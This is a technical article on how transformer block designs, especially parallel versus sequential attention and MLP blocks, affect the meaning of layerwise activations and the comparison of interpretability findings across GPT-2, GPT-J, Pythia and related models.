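# How transformer design changes what a layer's activation means

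## What is the activation at layer l, and what does a finding about it claim?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). It passes these vectors through a stack of numbered layers and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Interpretability researchers study what happens in between, and they often report their results by depth, such as that some property of the text becomes readable "at layer 12" or that the model recalls a fact "in the middle layers". They have usually measured an activation, which is the network's vector for a token at that depth.

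For example, one technique for translating activations into words is most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). To apply such a result to another model, researchers need to know what the vector at a given depth contains. That depends on how the layers are built, which developers have changed in several ways since the first transformers of 2017.

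GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), makes a convenient reference design, since its layers are simple and a good deal of interpretability work uses it. The defaults in the documentation page Hugging Face's *GPT-2* describe the smallest version: 12 layers, also called blocks, and vectors of 768 numbers. (Hugging Face maintains the software library through which many researchers run open models.)

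### Inside one block

GPT-2 starts by looking up a learned vector for each token, its embedding, and adding a second vector for the token's position. Call the result x₀. Every block then updates this vector twice. With xₗ for the vector after block l and mₗ for the vector halfway through the block, the two updates are:

mₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(Norm(xₗ₋₁))

xₗ = mₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(mₗ))

Attn is the attention sublayer, which moves information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both sublayers add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. The block is *sequential* because the MLP receives mₗ, which already includes the result of attention. It is *pre-norm* because normalisation acts only on the copy of the vector that enters a sublayer.

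An attention sublayer consists of several heads, 12 in the smallest GPT-2, and each head has four learned matrices. The head multiplies the current token's vector by its query matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors of the current and all earlier tokens by its key and value matrices to get a key and a value for each token. The dot product of the query with each key gives that token's score. The head divides the scores by the square root of its width (64 numbers, so the divisor is 8) and converts them into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using these weights and multiplies the result by its output matrix. Each head in GPT-2 has its own keys and values, which is called multi-head attention.

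Most code concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is the same as each head adding its own vector independently.

The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. There are usually four times as many neurons as entries in the vector, so 3,072 here.

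Normalisation keeps the numbers in a range where training is stable. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which for an input z computes

Norm(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of z, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Training sets γ and β; γ is the gain, one multiplier per coordinate. Each normalisation step has its own γ and β, and GPT-2 applies one more such step after the last block, just before the output matrix that produces the scores (logits) for the next token. Llama 2 and other later models use a variant, RMSNorm. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, it leaves out the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square.

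### The activation as a running total

Write aₖ for the vector that attention adds in block k, and fₖ for the vector that the MLP adds. Substituting the update equations into one another, block by block, gives

xₗ = x₀ + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (aₗ + fₗ)

The layer-l activation is the embedding plus the outputs of all sublayers up to that point. At layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2, it is the sum of the embedding, the outputs of 72 attention heads and 6 MLPs, and a few constant terms. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. They say a sublayer reads from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input matrices, and writes to it when it adds its output.

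What a layer writes to the stream stays there until a later write cancels it, so a property that is readable at layer 20 may have been there since layer 3. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do cancel earlier writes. Many writes also share the same space. In their example of a 50-layer model, the MLPs up to layer 25 have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons write to the stream. Individual coordinates mean little, because rotating the stream, together with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 300 in one model to correspond to coordinate 300 in another.

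The sum is exact, but later terms depend on earlier ones. The fifth MLP computes f₅ from a stream that already contains a₂, so deleting a₂ would also change f₅ and everything after it. We can therefore know a₂'s direct contribution to x₁₀ exactly without knowing its total effect.

Normalisation also makes the effect of a write depend on the rest of the stream. Many accounts, including that of Barez and colleagues, leave normalisation out of the equations because most of it can be merged into the neighbouring matrices: subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gain and adding the bias are all fixed operations. The division by σ can't be merged, because σ depends on the whole vector. As a result, doubling the stream before a sublayer leaves that sublayer's input practically unchanged, and a write of fixed size has less effect when the stream's norm is larger. Elhage and colleagues treat this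 as a variable reweighting of all the paths through a normalisation step, and concede that it makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove every LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model with only slightly worse predictions (cross-entropy loss rises by 0.03 for the largest one). But the ordinary GPT-2 still uses the rescaling. The forum post *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes some of its neurons, known as entropy neurons, which write in directions that the output matrix ignores. They affect the output only by changing the length of the stream, so a method that looks only at directions would miss them. A longer stream makes the final normalisation shrink all logits together, which makes the prediction less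 confident.

### Reading points and layer numbers

A researcher can take the vector from a sequential block at three places: before the block (xₗ₋₁), between attention and the MLP (mₗ), or after the block (xₗ). The vector after one block is the same as the vector before the next. Unless otherwise specified, it is best to read "the layer-l activation" as xₗ.

Software libraries can number the same activation differently. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, has traditionally called the three places `resid_pre`, `resid_mid` and `resid_post`, and it counts blocks from 0, so the output of the sixth block is number 5. Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the embedding as entry 0, so the same vector is entry 6. If a paper doesn't state its convention, a reader can misplace its "layer 6" by a whole block, which is 8% of the depth of a 12-block model. Names can also be ambiguous.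 The TransformerLens documentation page *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` for both the midpoint and the attention write, which are different vectors.

The last entry in the list could be the state before or after the final normalisation. The 12-block GPT-2 has 13 states, and a user of Hugging Face's forum asked, in *Last layer hidden state*, which version the library stores for the final one. The documentation mentions only the output of each layer, which doesn't answer the question. If a library stores the state after normalisation, the last entry is a rescaled version of the running total x₁₂. A plot of vector length by layer would then show a jump at the end that no block caused, and anyone who applied the final normalisation to that entry would be applying it twice.

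### How researchers use the activation

A probe is a simple classifier, often a single linear map, that researchers train to predict a property of the text from xₗ, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A probe's success shows that xₗ contains the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it, since the vector may carry information left over from earlier processing. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with that of a probe trained on random labels, because a flexible enough classifier can score well even when the vector contains very little information about the property.

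The logit lens needs no training. It skips the remaining blocks and applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to xₗ to show which tokens the model would then predict. This works to the extent that the intermediate vector already has the format of the final one. The tuned lens first passes xₗ through a learned affine map (a matrix and an offset), with a separate map for each layer, trained to bring the decoded prediction close to the model's actual output. This fixes much of the mismatch in format, but the lens may show the eventual prediction and hide the steps that lead to it.

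Activation patching tests whether an activation causally affects a model's answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. First, the model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. Next, the model processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". Finally, it processes the corrupted prompt again with one activation replaced by its stored clean value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation matters for the answer. The researcher can replace the stream at one token or what a single sublayer writes to it. Replacing all of xₗ at every token would be uninformative, because the later blocks of GPT-2 receive no other input and would reproduce the clean answer.

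The layer that patching singles out can depend heavily on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda re-examined a well-known claim that factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, concentrates in early-to-middle MLPs. They restored the outputs of five adjacent MLPs at a time, at the last token of the subject. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embedding, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in a different subject instead, the peak was far weaker. Across window sizes, the noise method gave peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, though they do not dismiss the noise results as illusory. Since these differences arose within one model, a difference in peaks between two architectures could also come from how each study corrupted its prompts, and that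 should be ruled out first.

Steering vectors change the activation deliberately. A common method averages xₗ over prompts that show some behaviour, subtracts the average over prompts that do not, and adds a multiple α of the difference to the stream while the model runs. Barez and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues that searched over layers and token positions for the direction that best controlled refusal, a model's tendency to turn down requests. Such a finding identifies a layer where an intervention worked well, but the model may compute the decision to refuse at a different layer.

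The right value of α depends on the length of the stream. Adding a vector of length 10 at a right angle to the stream turns a stream of length 100 by about 6 degrees and one of length 20 by about 27 degrees. After normalisation, the next sublayer receives mainly this change of direction.

### What a layerwise finding takes for granted

GPT-2's block design supports five assumptions behind statements of the form "this happens at layer l". Other designs weaken these assumptions one at a time.

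1. We know which computations have already happened. By xₗ the model has run l attention sublayers and l MLPs, and each MLP could use what attention in its own block had just written. Parallel blocks, in which attention and MLP both read xₗ₋₁, remove that last step and leave no midpoint to measure.

2. The vector is a plain sum. A write from block 3 is still part of x₁₀ at its original size, unless something cancelled it, and this is what allows researchers to split an activation or a logit into contributions. Post-norm designs normalise the stream itself after each addition and so rescale all earlier writes every time.

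3. The scale of the vector arises in a familiar way. In GPT-2 no normalisation step limits the size of a write once a sublayer has produced it, so a sublayer can make its contribution count for more by making it longer. Output normalisation rescales each write before adding it, which changes how the stream grows with depth and how large a steering vector has to be.

4. Every later head can read the vector in its own way. Each has separate query, key and value matrices, so a researcher can study what one head takes from the stream without touching its neighbours. Grouped-query attention makes several heads share one key and one value, so that part of the reading belongs to the group.

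5. All tokens at a given layer meet the same weights. One probe or one average difference can then describe layer l for the text as a whole. Mixture-of-experts routing sends different tokens to different MLPs, so two vectors with the same layer number may contain the writes of different networks.

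## What changes when attention and MLP run side by side?

In GPT-2, the MLP waits for attention and reads mₗ, the stream with attention's output already added. A *parallel block* removes this wait by giving both sublayers the stream as it entered the block. Written in one line each, the two designs are:

sequential: xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(xₗ₋₁ + aₗ))

parallel: xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(xₗ₋₁))

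Both designs compute attention's write, aₗ, in the same way. They differ only in whether the MLP's input includes it.

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki introduced the parallel block in 2021 with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 blocks. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, then used it in GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia. Pythia is a suite of 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, built for studying how language models develop during training and change with size (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). Google used parallel blocks in PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used them in Falcon. Cohere later used them in the 111-billion-parameter model described in *Command A* (2025).

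### One normalisation step or two

GPT-J normalises the stream once per block and passes the result to both sublayers. GPT-NeoX-20B has a separate normalisation step for each:

GPT-J: x + Attn(Norm₁(x)) + MLP(Norm₁(x))

GPT-NeoX-20B: x + Attn(Norm₁(x)) + MLP(Norm₂(x))

The second step was a mistake. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they meant to follow GPT-J and noticed the difference too late to restart training. In later experiments with small models, they found no effect on performance. Pythia also has two steps, according to the equations for its 70-million-parameter version in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026).

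It makes sense that the mistake did no harm. Both normalization steps act on the same vector, so they share μ and σ. Only γ and β can differ, and the matrices that follow can absorb both (β only if they have bias terms), so the two variants can compute the same functions. In a sequential block, σ differs between the two steps because attention changes the vector in between.

The variant matters to a researcher mainly when they read the normalised inputs. In GPT-J, the attention input and the MLP input are the same vector, while in GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia they are copies of one vector with their dimensions scaled differently. A probe trained on one copy needs its weights converted before it works on the other.

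### Why developers use parallel blocks

Developers run attention and the MLP side by side mainly for speed. They often split each weight matrix of a large model across several chips, a method called tensor parallelism. Each chip then computes only part of a sublayer's output, and the chips must exchange and add their parts in a step called an all-reduce. A sequential block needs two all-reduces in the forward pass, one after attention and one after the MLP. A parallel block needs only one, because each chip can add its parts of the attention and MLP outputs together before the exchange.

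How much time this saves depends on the hardware. Black and colleagues cite a 15% increase in training throughput in the software used for GPT-J. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) also cites 15% faster training, apparently from the PaLM report. For text generation on 64 chips, *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports that a sequential variant of PaLM 540B took 14% longer per step than the parallel original, because of extra communication between chips. The gap was smaller while the model processed the prompt.

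The largest saving comes from an experiment on four GPUs with slow connections between them. In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-block GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, once with each type of block. Training took 13.2 days with sequential blocks and 8.6 days with parallel blocks, which is 35% less. Communication can take up to 80% of training time on servers of this kind.

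Running attention and the MLP side by side has smaller benefits too. If the block normalises only once, the query matrix and the MLP's first matrix multiply the same vector, so software can merge them into one larger matrix, which chips process more efficiently. Cohere also overlaps the MLP's computation with the communication that attention needs.

Most evidence suggests that running attention and MLP in parallel doesn't reduce model quality. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports no measurable loss, and Cohere says the two designs perform equally well. The results for small models are disputed. Biderman and colleagues write that the PaLM and GPT-NeoX papers both report a loss of quality below 6 billion parameters. They still used parallel blocks throughout the Pythia suite, for consistency, and were surprised that it matched Meta's OPT models at every size. But OPT and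 Pythia also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of parallel blocks.

Kim and colleagues' experiment is better controlled. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was almost the same for the sequential model (17.75) and the parallel one (17.80). The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell from 48.5 for the sequential model to 45.9 for the parallel one. I would not read much into that average alone, because both models scored below 50% on WSC, a two-way task, which is worse than guessing. The fall on the reading task ReCoRD, from 57.4 to 48.6, is harder to dismiss.

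### The missing midpoint

A parallel block has no midpoint mₗ, so researchers can read the stream only before or after the block. They could still add aₗ to xₗ₋₁ after the run, but no sublayer receives that sum, so a probe trained on it would describe a state the model never uses.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) encountered this difference in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, when they looked for grammatical structure in several models. They trained linear maps to place words so that the distance between two words reflects the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. In GPT-2, they could read the stream at 26 places, two at the embedding (before and after adding the position vector) and two for each of the 12 blocks. In GPT-J, they could read it at only 29, one at the embedding and one for each of the 28 blocks.

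Vigneaux and colleagues tested midpoints in GPT-2, BERT and ModernBERT, and by their numbering a midpoint was the best place to probe in all three. In GPT-2 it came right after attention in the eighth block. GPT-J has no equivalent place, so comparing the two models' "best layers" would mean comparing a midpoint in GPT-2 with a block output in GPT-J. The practical loss may be small, though. When the researchers normalised GPT-2's vectors before probing, the best place moved to the end of the seventh block, and the share of correctly recovered links barely changed (77.4% instead of 77.6%).

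Parallel blocks also simplify one kind of patching experiment. Suppose a researcher replaces aₗ with its value from another run. In a sequential block, this changes xₗ both directly and through the MLP, which now receives a different input. In a parallel block, the MLP's output stays the same, so xₗ changes by exactly the difference between the old and new aₗ. Any further effect must come from later blocks.

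### Fewer successive steps

In a sequential model with L blocks, information can pass through 2L sublayers one after another. In a parallel model it can pass through only L, because the two sublayers of a block can't feed each other. GPT-J, a parallel model with 28 blocks, allows 28 successive sublayers, while a sequential model with the same number of blocks would allow 56.

The parallel design removes only the path from attention to the MLP in the same block. All other paths between sublayers already ran from one block to a later one in GPT-2, so a parallel model is not half as deep for every purpose. The table lists the smallest number of blocks that can hold a given chain of sublayers, where each sublayer uses the output of the one before it.

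| Chain | Sequential blocks | Parallel blocks |
|---|---|---|
| attention → attention | 2 | 2 |
| MLP → attention | 2 | 2 |
| attention → MLP | 1 | 2 |
| MLP → attention → MLP | 2 | 3 |
| attention → MLP → attention → MLP | 2 | 4 |

The parallel model needs one extra block for every step from attention to an MLP, but none for a circuit made up only of attention heads that use one another's output.

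### A worked example

Suppose an earlier token holds a bit a, the current token holds a bit b, and the model has to compute a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. Attention has to copy a to the current token, and an MLP has to combine the two bits. For simplicity, the stream has three coordinates, one for each bit and one for the answer, and there is no normalisation.

The current token starts as (0, b, 0). An attention head that always attends to the earlier token adds (a, 0, 0). In a sequential block, the MLP then receives (a, b, 0). It needs only two neurons, using the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero:

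h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

answer = h₁ − 2h₂

When a + b is 0, 1 or 2, the result is 0, 1 or 0, which equals a XOR b. The MLP writes this result to the third coordinate, so the stream after one block is (a, b, a XOR b).

In a parallel block, the first MLP receives (0, b, 0). Whatever it writes can depend only on b, so call it g(b). The stream after the block is

x₁ = (a, b, 0) + g(b)

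Both bits are now at the current token, but the MLP has not combined them. The second block's MLP can do so with the same two neurons, and the answer appears in x₂.

A linear classifier can't get the answer from x₁, however large the first MLP is. It computes a score S(a, b), a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and outputs 1 if the score is positive. Since x₁ is the sum of a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b, the score has the same form: S(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). It follows that

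S(0,0) + S(1,1) = S(0,1) + S(1,0)

because both sides equal u(0) + u(1) + v(0) + v(1). To get all four cases right, the classifier would need two scores on the left that are not positive and two on the right that are. That is impossible, so it gets at most three right. The score a + b − 0.5 achieves this, failing only when both bits are 1.

If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe would reach 75% accuracy at layer 1 and 100% at layer 2. At layer 1 the model has only brought the two bits together, though the 75% might look like a half-finished computation. A nonlinear probe could reach 100% at layer 1 by combining the bits itself.

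The argument assumes a head that only copies a. Because attention weights depend on both tokens, a different head could attend strongly to the earlier token only when the two bits match. The strength of its attention would then indicate their XOR, so x₁ could contain the XOR even in a parallel model. The classifier must also read x₁ directly, because a normalised copy is divided by σ, which depends on both bits. The parallel design therefore rules out one way of computing XOR in the first block, but other ways may remain.

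### What the first MLP can do

The first MLP of a parallel model can't use any context, since no attention has reached the stream before it. In most models with this design it can't use the token's position either. Instead of GPT-2's position vectors, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, PaLM and Falcon use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys inside attention so that their dot product reflects the distance between two tokens. As Vigneaux and colleagues note for GPT-J, this position information never enters the stream. (Command A uses rotary encoding in some layers and none in the others, with the same result.)

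The first MLP's output, f₁, therefore depends only on the current token. The word "bank" gets the same f₁ after "river" as after "savings". Pythia-70M has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so its first MLP can produce at most 50,304 different outputs, and a researcher could compute all of them without running the model on any text. In effect, x₀ + f₁ is a second, larger embedding table. If a probe can recover from x₁ which sense of "bank" the text uses, that information came from attention. Pythia-70M has only six layers, so this restriction applies to a sixth of its MLPs.

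Running attention and MLP side by side also affects patching. The earlier prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum both end in the token "in", so in GPT-J, f₁ at that token is identical in the two runs and swapping it has no effect. A plot of patching effects would show zero for the first MLP at the last token, whether or not the corresponding MLP in a sequential model helps to recall the city.

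### How much models rely on the removed path

Models trained with sequential blocks use the path from attention to the MLP in the same block. When Kim and colleagues cut this path in every block of GPT-2, while still letting attention write to the residual stream, the model's predictions became much worse, though not nearly as bad as when they removed attention altogether. But their parallel model, trained from the start without the path, reached almost the same perplexity as the sequential one. Models can evidently learn to do without the path, so ablating it in a trained sequential model overstates its importance.

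One reason may be that most MLPs lose little of their input. In block 20 of a parallel model, the MLP reads a stream with 19 attention outputs instead of 20. Kim and colleagues found that MLP inputs in GPT-2 are very similar from one block to the next, even though the attention outputs differ a lot. The first block is the exception, because its MLP loses the only attention output it would have had. Removing the first attention sublayer from GPT-2 did far more damage than removing any later one.

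Kim and colleagues used this observation to design a variant called FAL, in which each MLP also receives the first block's attention output:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(xₗ₋₁) + Norm(a₁))

Training took 8.6 days, as with ordinary parallel blocks, and perplexity fell to 17.55, below that of the sequential model. But the variant changes what the layer-l activation means in another way, because later MLPs now receive a₁ through a separate connection. Replacing all of xₗ at every token would therefore no longer determine everything that follows.

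### What stays the same

In an ordinary parallel model, the residual stream is still the only connection between blocks. The layer-l activation xₗ is still a plain sum, which researchers can split into contributions exactly as in GPT-2. Probes, the logit lens and steering vectors apply to xₗ without modification.

A parallel model with 2L blocks could exactly reproduce any sequential model with L blocks by using only attention in the odd-numbered blocks and only the MLP in the even-numbered ones. In practice, developers don't add blocks to compensate for the parallel design. The parallel model Pythia-160M, for example, has the same number of blocks and the same vector length as the smallest GPT-2.

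If a parallel model uses the same method as a sequential one, a result that needs one step from attention to an MLP will appear one block later. In GPT-J, one block is less than 4% of the depth. A result that needs several such steps will appear several blocks later, so subtracting one from every layer number would not align the two models' layers. Trained models may learn different methods, which could make the delay smaller or remove it, so researchers have to measure the shift in models such as GPT-J and Pythia.

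## Do findings from sequential models hold in GPT-J and Pythia?

The block equations predict a small delay in parallel models, because an MLP can't use a block's attention output until the next block. Researchers have studied how models of both designs recall facts, join word fragments, process syntax and divide work between layers, so we can compare their results with this prediction. But they didn't choose their models to isolate the effect of block design. For example, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J share a tokeniser, but GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks and vectors of 1,600 numbers, while GPT-J has 28 blocks and vectors of 4,096. The two models were also trained on different text and encode position differently.

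### Factual recall

The claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLPs comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which tested the model on 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Patching the original residual stream back in at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

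A second test checked whether the MLPs use the restored information. The researchers again restored the stream at one layer, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the noisy run. Restoring an early layer then no longer helped, while restoring a later layer helped almost as much as before. The MLPs between those layers must therefore turn information about the subject into something the model needs for its answer. Freezing the attention sublayers instead did not produce this difference between early and late layers.

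In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the freezing test on GPT-J. They describe recall as a sequence in which early attention gathers the subject's name at its last token, MLPs add facts about the subject, and later attention carries the facts to the end of the prompt. Freezing the MLPs again removed much of the effect of early states, but it made less difference after layer 8. From this they identified layers 3 to 8 as the critical range.

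GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts at a similar relative depth. Layer 15 is 31% of the way through GPT-2 XL, and layer 8 is 29% of the way through GPT-J. These figures aren't quite comparable, because layer 15 marks the strongest state and layer 8 marks the end of a range. The recall sequence contains one step from attention to an MLP, so the parallel design should delay it by one block, but these measurements are too coarse to show that delay.

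One difference was that GPT-J's earliest attention layers also had a strong effect, whereas attention at the subject contributed little in GPT-2 XL. The parallel design probably didn't cause this, because patching attention's output in GPT-J leaves the MLP of the same block unchanged, which should make attention look less important.

The researchers then inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J by changing the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. The edited model gave the inserted answer for 96.7% of the prompts and 89.7% of paraphrased ones. GPT-J evidently uses the output of these MLPs about a subject, but this doesn't prove that training stored facts there. The exact layer may not matter much. In their work on GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

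Comparisons with Pythia are harder to interpret. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) extends a study of GPT-2 to Pythia-6.9B, using prompts where a true answer competes with a false one. In Pythia, attention had most of its influence in the early layers, and the MLPs contributed more to the true answer in the last ones. But the two models received different prompts because, as *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) points out, each test set contained only facts that the model could answer. Pythia-6.9B is much larger than GPT-2 and knows more difficult facts, so its prompts probably required more recall. A difference between the models could come from the choice of prompts instead of from their design.

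Pythia-160M and the smallest GPT-2 are a closer match because they have the same depth and vector length. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that factual recall depends on a single, highly specific attention head in both. This need not conflict with the evidence for MLPs in GPT-2 XL, where attention was also important at the last token. To compare numbers, GPT-2 relied on two attention heads, while Pythia relied on five heads and some late MLPs. The two models still differ in training data, tokeniser and position encoding. A tokeniser that splits numbers differently could change how a model compares them.

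### Joining the fragments of a word

A tokeniser often splits a word into fragments, which the model has to combine before it can use the word's meaning. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this process in twelve models. They studied Llama 2 7B, a sequential model with 32 blocks, in the most detail.

They took single-token words and split them into fragments. Near the end of the model, they compared the vector at the last fragment with the vector for the intact word, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Llama 2 reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or" (0.91) but did much worse on "error" from "err" and "or" (0.48).

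Both splits end in "or", so any difference at that token must come from the first fragment, through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the final vector moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, copying attention's output in Layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single sublayer's output. (They count from 0, so Layer 1 is the second block.)

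They also built pairs that share the first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". The output of Layer 1 attention was nearly the same in both runs, and copying it closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the Layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore delivers information about the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with the second.

If GPT-J and Pythia use the same method, a single parallel block can't perform both steps, so an MLP at least one block later has to combine the fragments. Llama 2 also takes more than one block. For pairs that share the last fragment, the MLP in Layer 2 had the largest effect.

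Busigin and Pinter found the same order, attention first and then the MLP, in all twelve models. The table shows how early information from the first fragment reaches the last one. Each number is the first layer, counting from 0, where copying the whole stream at the last fragment closes at least 80% of the gap. The second column adds the block design, which is missing from their list of model properties.

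| Model | Block | Position encoding | 2 fragments | 3 fragments | 4 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | parallel | rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B | parallel | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | sequential | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sequential | rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | sequential | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | sequential | learned | 5 | 8 | 11 |
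| GPT-2 Large | sequential | learned | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | sequential | learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | sequential | learned | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | sequential | learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter hypothesize that the differences come from position encoding, but they have not tested this. With rotary encoding, a head can pick out the previous token directly by its distance. A model with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, must first compute which token came just before from two absolute positions. In their explanation, BLOOM's result for short words is intermediate because it uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores as distance grows.

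The block design is unlikely to explain the difference, although all the parallel models in the table use rotary encoding and all the models with learned positions are sequential. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 are sequential models with rotary encoding, and for two-fragment words both reach the threshold at layer 2, between GPT-J and Pythia. Two models are not much evidence, and no model in the table combines parallel blocks with learned positions. But parallel blocks only remove the path from attention to the MLP in the same layer, which doesn't explain why GPT-J reaches the threshold six layers before GPT-2 XL.

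The results for longer words also fit the block equations. A word with four fragments needs several attention steps in a row because its middle fragments pass information along, and the parallel design doesn't delay these steps. For four-fragment words, the parallel models reach the threshold at layers 5 and 6, and the sequential models with rotary encoding reach it at layer 5.

None of these numbers tests the predicted delay between attention and the MLP. All later blocks still run after the researchers copy the stream at one layer, so the copy can work as soon as the stream contains the information from the first fragment, even if no MLP has combined it with the second. GPT-J's result of layer 1 means that attention has delivered the information by then, but an MLP in layer 2 or later can still combine the two.

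Busigin and Pinter located the MLP step separately, by putting each MLP's output from a failed run into a successful one and measuring the damage. In every model, the damage peaked while attention was still reading the first fragment or just afterwards. For the rotary models as a group, the peaks are in layers 1 to 4 according to the main text and layers 2 to 4 according to the appendix. Both ranges are compatible with a delay in GPT-J and Pythia, but they also include Llama 2 and Gemma 2, so we can't use them to show that the peaks come later in the parallel models. The two ranges also differ by one layer, which is as large as the delay in question. It follows from the equations that the two steps fall in different blocks in GPT-J and Pythia, but we can't tell from these ranges how far apart they are.

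Position encoding may also explain the strong early attention in GPT-J's factual recall. A subject's name often has several tokens, which attention has to combine. If GPT-J does this in one or two blocks and GPT-2 XL spreads it over seven or more, each early attention sublayer would matter more in GPT-J.

### Where syntax is easiest to read

Vigneaux and colleagues, who encountered the missing midpoint when probing for syntax, found the best reading point in each of five models. BERT, ModernBERT and DeBERTa are encoders, so each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The table converts the reading-point numbers into blocks, counting a midpoint as half a block. The last column gives the share of grammatical links that the best probe recovered.

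| Model | Blocks | Best reading point | Fractional depth | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12 | midpoint of block 8 (16 of 0–25) | 63% | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | midpoint of block 8 (16 of 0–25) | 63% | 77.6% |
| ModernBERT | 22 | midpoint of block 15 (30 of 0–45) | 66% | 76.2% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 12 | end of block 9 (9 of 0–12) | 75% | 78.8% |
| GPT-J | 28 | end of block 8 (8 of 0–28) | 29% | 78.3% |

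The preference for midpoints in BERT, GPT-2 and ModernBERT may mean little (Vigneaux and colleagues did not read DeBERTa's midpoints). They print only one pair of neighbouring scores, for GPT-2 with and without normalisation. These differ by 0.14 percentage points, or about 47 of the 33,686 links in the comparison data. That is less than the sampling error of a single score, which is about 0.23 points if we treat each link as independent. The researchers also trained only one probe at each point, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs.

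The difference in depth is much larger. Syntax is easiest to read around two-thirds of the way through most of these models, but less than a third of the way through GPT-J. The parallel design can't easily explain this, since a parallel model should need more blocks for the same computation.

The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-J disappears when measured in blocks. Both models, like BERT, reach their best score in the eighth block or at its end. This could be a coincidence, as ModernBERT doesn't reach its best score until the fifteenth. GPT-J also has about 48 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, and its vectors are more than five times as long. Any of these differences could change how early in the model syntax becomes readable.

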